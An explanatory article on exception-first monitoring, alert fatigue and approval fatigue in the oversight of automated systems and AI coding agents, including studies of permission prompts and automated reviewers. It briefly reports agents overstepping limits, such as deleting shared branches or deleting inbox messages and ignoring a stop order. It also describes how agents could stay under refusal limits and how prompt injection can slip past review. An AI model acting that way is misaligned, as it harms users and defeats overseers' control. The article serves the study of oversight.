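# Exception-first monitoring and alert fatigue in the human oversight of automated systems and AI

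## What exception-first monitoring is

In exception-first monitoring, the person supervising an automated system sees its failures and doubtful cases, while routine successes are summarized or hidden. A detector, which can be a rule, a threshold or a statistical model, selects what to show. A flag it shows to a person is called an alert, or usually an alarm in industrial plants and hospitals. This saves the supervisor a great deal of attention but makes them dependent on the detector, because an event it misses may never be seen by anyone.

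Business managers know the idea as management by exception. AccountingTools' *Management by exception definition* gives the example of a company controller who tells management about an expense only when it runs well over plan, such as by 20 per cent. Managing this way requires a definition of an exception, but Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that the literature had hardly tried to provide one. Lewis defined it as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". That suits a budget better than a fleet of software agents, whose supervisor also wants to hear about odd events that nobody can yet explain.

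The main alternatives to exception-first monitoring are approval of every action and continuous watching. A club that requires a second signature on every cheque uses approval, as do coding tools that ask for consent before each command. A lifeguard uses continuous watching, looking at the pool whether or not anyone is in difficulty. The three forms differ most in what happens when the person is distracted. A distracted co-signer holds up payments or signs without reading, and a distracted lifeguard may overlook a drowning swimmer. Under exception-first monitoring, a supervisor's distraction makes no visible difference until an alert arrives. This makes the scheme attractive, but it also means that problems with it can go unnoticed for a long time.

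In aviation, management by exception has a slightly different meaning. The automation flies the whole planned route unless the pilot objects. The exception is the pilot's objection, so the arrangement needs no detector.

### Supervisory control

All these forms are based on supervisory control, an idea that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out for systems such as undersea vehicles and remote manipulators. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a situation in which a person, with a computer's help, interprets what is happening and sets subgoals that a computer then works towards automatically. One computer shows the person the state of the system and takes commands. Others, often many of them, sit with the machinery and run the fast loop of measuring and correcting.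 The communication link between the two sides may be too slow or narrow for the person to steer from moment to moment. The person's jobs are to plan the task, teach it to the machine (that is, give the commands), monitor the execution, discover when the machine has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from experience.

In exception-first monitoring, a detector does much of the work of finding problems, and the person monitors only what it passes on. The other tasks on that list, planning, teaching, intervening and learning, stay with the person.

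This change is driven by the number of processes each person has to supervise. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, compared the supervisor to a boss who gives a human subordinate goals and constraints and leaves the execution to them. He traced a progression from hands-on control to a last stage in which one person supervises several processes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes that last stage with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One supervisor cannot review every decision made by a fleet of agents, so the supervisor has to choose which agents to scrutinize. The rules for calling in a person then have to balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk that an agent, left alone, does something irreversible.

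Many software developers have already moved away from watching their coding agents continuously. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents, showed them Sheridan's stages, and then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The resulting framework adds a stage to Sheridan's called Wait, in which developers leave the agent running and do something else. One participant planned the next task during this time, and another watched YouTube. The framework also separates Review, the inspection of finished work, from Monitor. The researchers later coded 30 Reddit threads about coding agents and marked 366 passages about Review and 73 about Monitor. These counts measure what people write about, which may not be how they spend their time, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also reports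 that its participants did little monitoring in real time. They did part of their oversight earlier, through settings and plans agreed with the agent.

A developer who waits is not yet monitoring by exception, since nothing may alert them before the work is done. One Reddit user in the study by Park and colleagues had closed that gap with "monitors for when my agents get hung or stuck in place". Such a crude detector would catch a stalled agent but miss one that was busy doing the wrong thing. This difficulty goes back to the theory's origins in Sheridan's framework, which, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes, suited physical systems with clear ground truth. The pressure in a tank, for example, is either over the limit or not, but someone may have to read an agent's rewrite of a program to find out whether it is what the developer wanted.

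### Bainbridge's ironies

Sheridan's list covers what the supervisor should do, but not whether a person in that position will still be able to do it. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons for doubt in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and gives them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This usually leaves the operator to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't.

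Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. And operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more than ordinary skill.

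Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm should therefore watch for rare abnormalities. But the operator probably won't notice when the alarm system is not working properly, because operators stop checking equipment that has behaved well for a long time. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

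The argument strongly supports using alarms instead of continuous watching, but it also undermines exception-first monitoring's assumption that the person an alarm summons will be ready. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. Frequent alarms at least give operators practice in thinking about the process.

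The paper is short and argues from other people's studies and plant experience. It does not measure how much worse a supervisor becomes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and gather newer evidence that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They call this evidence emerging, and some of it is self-reported by developers. Their most worrying point extends Bainbridge's remark that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand and relied on that experience. Someone who learns a trade with an agent from the first day may never acquire the skill.

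Unlike an aircraft in flight, a coding agent can often be paused with little loss. Bainbridge allowed that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and causes little loss. But the pause has to come before the harm, because it can't bring back customer records that the agent has already sent out.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A detector either flags an event or lets it pass, and the event either is a real problem or is not, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a real problem is a catch, and letting one pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless event is a false alarm, and letting one pass is a correct silence. Correct silences are by far the most common outcome in most systems, but people rarely count them.

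An invented firm will serve to put numbers on these. Its coding agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous: an agent deletes files that it should have left alone, say, or makes private data public. Suppose also that the detector flags nine of the ten dangerous actions and one in a hundred of the harmless ones. No real company supplied any of these figures. They are there to keep the arithmetic easy, and a day at the firm comes out like this, to the nearest whole action:

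| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (10) | 9 catches | 1 miss |
| Harmless (9,990) | 100 false alarms | 9,890 correct silences |

The base rate is the share of all events that are real problems, here ten in 10,000. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, here one per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are for real problems. The firm's supervisor receives 109 alerts a day and nine of them are real, so precision is about 8 per cent.

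People easily confuse the last two, and can take a false-alarm rate of one per cent to mean that 99 alerts in a hundred are genuine. At this firm about 92 in a hundred are false, because there are so many harmless actions that even one per cent of them far exceeds the number of dangerous actions caught. Even if the detector caught all ten dangerous actions, precision would rise only to 9 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

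Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives a harder example from computer security. A small installation with a few tens of workstations writes about a million log records a day. At ten records per event, that is 100,000 events, of which perhaps two are break-ins. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand produces about 100 false alarms a day, so at best about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, the detector must catch every break-in and wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. These inputs are also assumptions, although Axelsson took the number of records per break-in from an earlier study of real logs. The invented firm's problem is easier because dangerous actions are fifty times as common among its events as break-ins are among Axelsson's.

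The table also shows more than any supervisor could see. A supervisor can investigate the alerts and separate the catches from the false alarms, but the one missed action looks the same on the display as the 9,890 harmless actions that raised no alert. The firm would therefore not know that there were ten dangerous actions to find.

### Too many alerts and too few

The scheme can fail in two opposite ways. One is alert fatigue, in which alerts come so often, and so few of them matter, that people respond slowly, carelessly or not at all. Axelsson expected staff to ignore a detector well before its precision fell to 2 per cent, and judged that most operators would have lost faith in it once half its alarms were false. Axelsson based that judgement on studies of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment with security staff. He also cites advice from 1948 that an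 intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax about another. Fatigue adds a second kind of miss, in which the detector flags the dangerous action but the person does nothing.

The opposite failure occurs when alerts are so rare that people stop looking. This is called automation complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system less than its risk of failure warrants. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes supervisors of highly reliable AI systems whose attention drifts and who become less sensitive to abnormal signals, until they appear to be supervising but have given up independent judgement. The display doesn't show them that anything is wrong, because a broken detector can produce the same empty list of alerts as a day without trouble.

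The obvious fix for either failure makes the other more likely. Suppose the supervisor, tired of 109 alerts a day, has the threshold raised until only two or three come through. False alarms fall, but some of the nine catches become misses, and the supervisor now has less reason to look for them. Ordering the supervisor to look anyway does little to help. Plants have tried making operators keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

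## Approving every action, and why reviewers stop reading

Requiring approval for every action seems to avoid both failures. It needs no detector, and nothing consequential happens until a person agrees to it. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for consent before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can run any program on the computer). A prompt displays the command, and work resumes when the user agrees. Users can often approve more than the single action shown. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

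Some tools reduce prompts by using a sandbox, an enclosed environment where the agent can work freely but can't, for example, reach the internet. A prompt appears only when the agent needs to step outside the sandbox. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones.

That still leaves plenty of prompts, and many are hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports that counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that sometimes the command doesn't contain the information the user needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the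 default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if it goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one.

### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August, Anthropic put the share at 97 per cent. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

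An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't by itself show that anyone has stopped reading. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 in 100. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines requests in the user's place, approves around 99 per cent of them. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, since a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent may only mean that the agents were proposing fewer bad commands.

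Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed and 21 per cent said they approved by default; some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the point of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

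Many developers who carefully check the code their agents write still approve some agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or connecting to the internet. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully checked most or all of their agents' code and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

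Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

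Many users turn the prompts off entirely. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, actions were approved automatically. A tool that prompts too often can therefore protect its users less than one that rarely prompts.

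### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whether or not the tester approved it.

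The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic built to replace the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Those four numbers are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
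|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the person or the check is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is about half a percentage point more than the check stops alone. The gain is small partly because people tended to miss the same commands as the check. If their refusals had been unrelated to its decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Perhaps some commands looked less alarming than others.

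People also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have refused about 179 commands and still approved 874. They may have approved so many from the start because they brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or because they didn't recognize the commands as dangerous. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which matters because showing fewer prompts might break the habit but would not help anyone understand what a command does.

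Users may not do this badly on real projects. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and a careless click had no consequences for them. Nearly a third of the respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects, so the same testers might have been more alert when working with their employer's database. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful during the test. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also weaker evidence than it appears, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

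Anthropic also sells the product. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, alongside a figure showing that business customers who use auto mode finish more code changes. The comparison scored only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Even so, people working on their own projects would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode's check.

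*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions. But the prompts were in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in a session. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

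Shorter lists of requests did not make people stricter in Yan's study. For the second group, a model let eight routine actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven bad ones, yet these participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the bad actions, slightly less than the people who saw everything. A third group could set their own rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the bad actions that came back to them. Some participants doubtless liked what the assistant was offering. Of the 34 people who had to decide on every action, 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

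### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

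These are shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, ten in each did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it also flagged 150 harmless manual sessions and 400 harmless auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3 per cent for manual (10 in 160) and 2.4 per cent for auto mode (10 in 410), even though the two modes were equally safe.

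Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic was already warning in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval, so accidents there would be more serious however well they reviewed. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, which makes it less likely to be a product of the chosen cut-off but doesn't solve either problem. The experiment is better evidence because the people and the check reviewed the same commands.

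### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Users can still switch back to the old mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls Manual mode.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without any review. For most other actions, including shell commands that no narrower rule already permits, a second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether the user has authorized the action. If so, the action proceeds; otherwise the agent receives a refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, usually without a prompt to the user. As an example of what auto mode is meant to block, Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up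 old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Repeated refusals bring the user back into the process. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running unattended, the program ends instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for Codex, with limits of three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, within one turn (the stretch of work that follows a message from the user). The turn then ends with a warning. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the automated reviewer also examines the retry and can refuse it again.

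These rules count how often the check refuses the agent, regardless of how much harm each action would have done. An attempt to wipe a database adds one to the count, and so does a harmless command that the check blocked by mistake. If the agent then finds a safer route, the user may never learn about the attempt on the database, which would have been a useful sign of what the agent might try next time. The limits also let an agent keep working despite regular refusals. In Codex, any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent whose requests fail once in every six would never reach either limit. In Claude Code, the same agent would eventually reach twenty refusals.

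Automated review greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval under manual review, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found another way, so only three reached the user. The user sees the right actions only if the reviewer judges them accurately, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of Anthropic's equivalent, found that Anthropic's reviewer missed more than the company had reported.

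### Where people still review

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and worries more about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. A software package might include an instruction to fetch some files with a second package before running its tests, and that second package could steal data. This looks like an ordinary set-up step, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because that relies less on a person or machine spotting the bad command.

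Mitchell and colleagues object to the prompts themselves, arguing that developers build agents to display their processing on the agents' own terms, so users have to keep approving things just to let the work continue. If they are right, Anthropic's experiment shows that people review poorly when the task is badly designed, but not how well they could review with better information. Users' rejection of 39 per cent of plans fits this view, as does the closer scrutiny from developers who look at diffs. Some platforms already let reviewers do more than accept or refuse. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person change the details of a proposed action or add context before it runs. The same document reports a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may deliberately induce approval fatigue, which would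 make a long series of prompts a weakness.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers use), Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. It conceded in its March article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. But turning the prompts back on doesn't make people review carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The advice makes more sense if the person saves their attention for a few important changes, reads those in full, and leaves routine commands to the check.

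Experienced users seem to have chosen to move away from approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring, and argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

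The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more steering, and the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approval. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of this measures how often a user stopped something dangerous in time. Even someone who is watching can struggle to do so. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

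## What supervising by exception saves, and the cost of late handover

Supervising by exception lets one person look after more systems, and robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many. They call the number fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define it as the number of robots that one person can control at the same time. It rises with the time a robot can work before it needs attention, and falls with the time the person takes to deal with it. The usual version is:

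fan-out = (time unattended ÷ time per intervention) + 1

If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of help, the person can help five others while it runs, for a total of six. Olsen and Wood's own version doesn't add one for the first robot, but it counts all the time a robot is active, including any work it does while the person helps it. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working throughout. If it stops for help, as a coding agent does when it asks a question, theirs gives one fewer because it counts only the robots that are working.

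The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. Suppose an agent needs approval for every action and runs for two minutes between requests, and its user takes a minute on average to consider each one. The user can supervise 2 ÷ 1 + 1, or three, agents. Now suppose a detector passes on only the hardest request in every ten. Each agent then runs for 20 minutes at a time, but the hard request takes four minutes to consider, so the user can supervise 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six, agents. Removing nine in ten interruptions only doubles the number of agents, because the hard requests already took four of every ten minutes the user spent on approvals.

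Real supervisors also lose time between interventions. Going from one agent to another means recalling what the second one was doing and why, which might add a minute each time. And agents don't politely take turns to stop. One may wait while the user deals with another, or because the user hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the time per intervention. With a wait of five minutes, the example becomes:

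| Agents one user can supervise | Approval of every action | Exception-first monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No delays | 3 | 6 |
| One minute to switch | 2 | 5 |
| One minute to switch and five minutes' wait | 1.3 | 3 |

The bottom row needs careful reading because waiting uses up only the agent's time, while switching uses up the user's attention. Cummings and Mitchell count waiting time because an aircraft that isn't getting the help it needs performs below standard, which could be dangerous. A coding agent that has merely paused may be able to wait for hours. Even so, five agents would be too many for most people. Each would need five minutes in every 25, so the user would be busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Three agents would keep the user busy for 60 per cent of the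 time and four for 80 per cent.

Careless supervision scores well on this formula. By its estimate, a user who approved each request in 15 seconds without reading it could run nine agents.

Olsen and Wood tested their version in competitions where eight people at a time raced for prizes. Each player used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and tried again, and the most advanced planned a route around nearby obstacles they could sense. On average, players kept 1.5 of the simple robots moving, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners. Olsen and Wood could not directly measure how long a player spent thinking about each robot, so they estimated it by dividing the robots' average active time by the fan-out. The estimate was about the same for all three types, as expected with identical controls. In mazes with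 fewer obstacles, the number of planners in motion rose to 9.1. On a smaller screen that required scrolling, it fell to 4.0.

They had first tried to predict fan-out from how long each robot could run when left completely alone, but the predictions were too high. Players stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short errands when they didn't trust it with long ones. So even if a firm's agents can work for an hour without help, its staff may not leave them alone that long.

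### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft that flew their planned routes unaided. The supervisors had to change the plans when threats or targets changed, which happened seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other.

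Once a supervisor had selected an aircraft in difficulty, sending it a solution took 81.5 seconds on average. When several aircraft needed help together, the average wait in the queue was 35.0 seconds. But when an aircraft needed help and the supervisor didn't realize it, the average wait was 263.7 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. The simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the proportions are more informative than the times in seconds. Better controls would have saved much less time than getting supervisors to notice problems sooner. An alert could get them to notice sooner, provided the system detected the problem.

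Three participants used each of the four displays. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent in this version and by up to 67 per cent in the others. People struggled most with a display that recommended ways to smooth out busy periods later in the mission. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft already in trouble. With so few people per display, the exact percentages could easily change in a larger experiment.

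### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

In aviation, management by exception means that the automation acts unless a person vetoes the action. Researchers contrast it with management by consent, in which a person must approve every action. Comparing the two shows what happens when a system treats a person's silence as permission, as exception-first monitoring also does. Neither needs a detector, so the comparison can't be used to judge how well flagging works.

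In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft under manual control, consent and exception. One group always received correct advice from the computer, while the other received advice that was deliberately wrong 5 per cent of the time, without being warned. Consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, although participants' ratings of workload and trust also depended on the other conditions.

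This doesn't contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who didn't test a version in which the computer proposed to fire and then waited for consent. But Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four aircraft. The fan-out formula suggests that requiring consent would become harder to sustain with more aircraft, because each one repeatedly has to wait for the operator's approval.

Requiring consent can fail even when the people asked are professionals and the requests are few. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and let the action go ahead. Anthropic's 1,053 testers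 similarly let dangerous commands go ahead.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's present one is a goal conflict. In an implementation conflict, the instruction makes sense, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't want. The pilots in the 2001 study did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

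Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, attributes this to how pilots check. They look at the readings that should confirm what they asked for, so they tend to overlook any other change. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already set for the descent. The pilot sees the correct runway and may not notice the deletion. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug could make the same mistake by checking that the bug is gone and missing a security setting that the agent also changed.

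Telling people to be suspicious may not help. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps the distrustful pilots were uneasy but didn't know where to look. In all these cases the automation needed the pilots' consent before acting, so the research can't show whether they would have caught more or fewer conflicts if it had acted unless stopped.

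### Stepping in too early or too late

Air traffic planners in the 1990s wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers, who had directed every flight, would step in only for a conflict, crowded airspace or some other danger. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods tested this arrangement before anyone had built the system. They gave four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the proposed rules and a picture of a future radar screen. In the test scenario, an aircraft near a stream of rush-hour traffic lost its radio and altitude reporting just after it had begun to climb, so nobody could tell how high it would go or where it would try to land.

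One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Another objected that suddenly acquiring so many would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would produce more messages than the controllers could handle. If they took over only the leading aircraft, they would be directing some aircraft but not others in the same airspace. A general warning would help little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft was going to do. Eventually, one of the controllers asked whether they had to do anything at all.

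Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention determines what kind is possible. Early on, nobody knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so the controller has to restrict many of them and has little evidence to justify this to their pilots. Later, the controller can see which aircraft are in danger, but may have time only to take detailed command of a few of them as the situation gets worse. Experience may not teach a controller when to act. If an early intervention works, nothing happens, so the controller never learns whether it was necessary and may wait longer next time. A close call then drives them back to acting early.

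A device that flags exceptions faces the same dilemma, because someone has to set its threshold in advance. A low threshold triggers the alert before there is good reason to act, and a high one delays it until the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods also argue that the threshold is based on the wrong thing. Two converging aircraft are an anomaly, a departure from what should be happening, but they are an exception for the supervisor to deal with only if the pilots aren't handling the situation. The distance between the aircraft doesn't show whether the pilots are about to turn.

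They would prefer automation that keeps reporting how hard it is working to keep things on target, so the supervisor can ask questions before taking over. For example, a coding agent might report that three attempts at a repair have failed and that it is about to try a riskier one.

In this exploratory study, six people discussed a static picture of an incident that the researchers had designed to be difficult, so the results can't show how often controllers would be caught in this way. The participants had no hard time limit, which should have made the decision easier than it would be at work, but they still couldn't agree. Dekker and Woods found the same connection between the timing and type of intervention in further exercises with thunderstorms, turbulence and loss of cabin pressure.

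Late handover also puts people at a mental disadvantage. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. In the five conditions, the program gave no help, offered advice, proposed a decision and waited for consent, acted unless the person vetoed it, or was fully automated. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

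People who had worked under full automation were slower to decide after the failure. They had taken in the basic facts as well as anyone else but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had worked at intermediate levels of automation lost less understanding. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that monitoring automated decisions is more passive than making decisions oneself. If so, showing supervisors all the data during routine operation won't be enough to prepare them for a handover.

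This also complicates the fan-out formula, which treats the time unattended and the time per intervention as independent. Suppose an improved agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20. At five minutes per intervention, the user could supervise nine agents instead of five. But if the longer absence means the user needs eight minutes to understand and solve each problem, the user could supervise only six.

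### Whether more automation makes recovery harder

Researchers disagree about how general this drawback is. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation. The degree rises as the machine does more of the work and takes on later stages, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also weakened people's grasp of the situation and made performance worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

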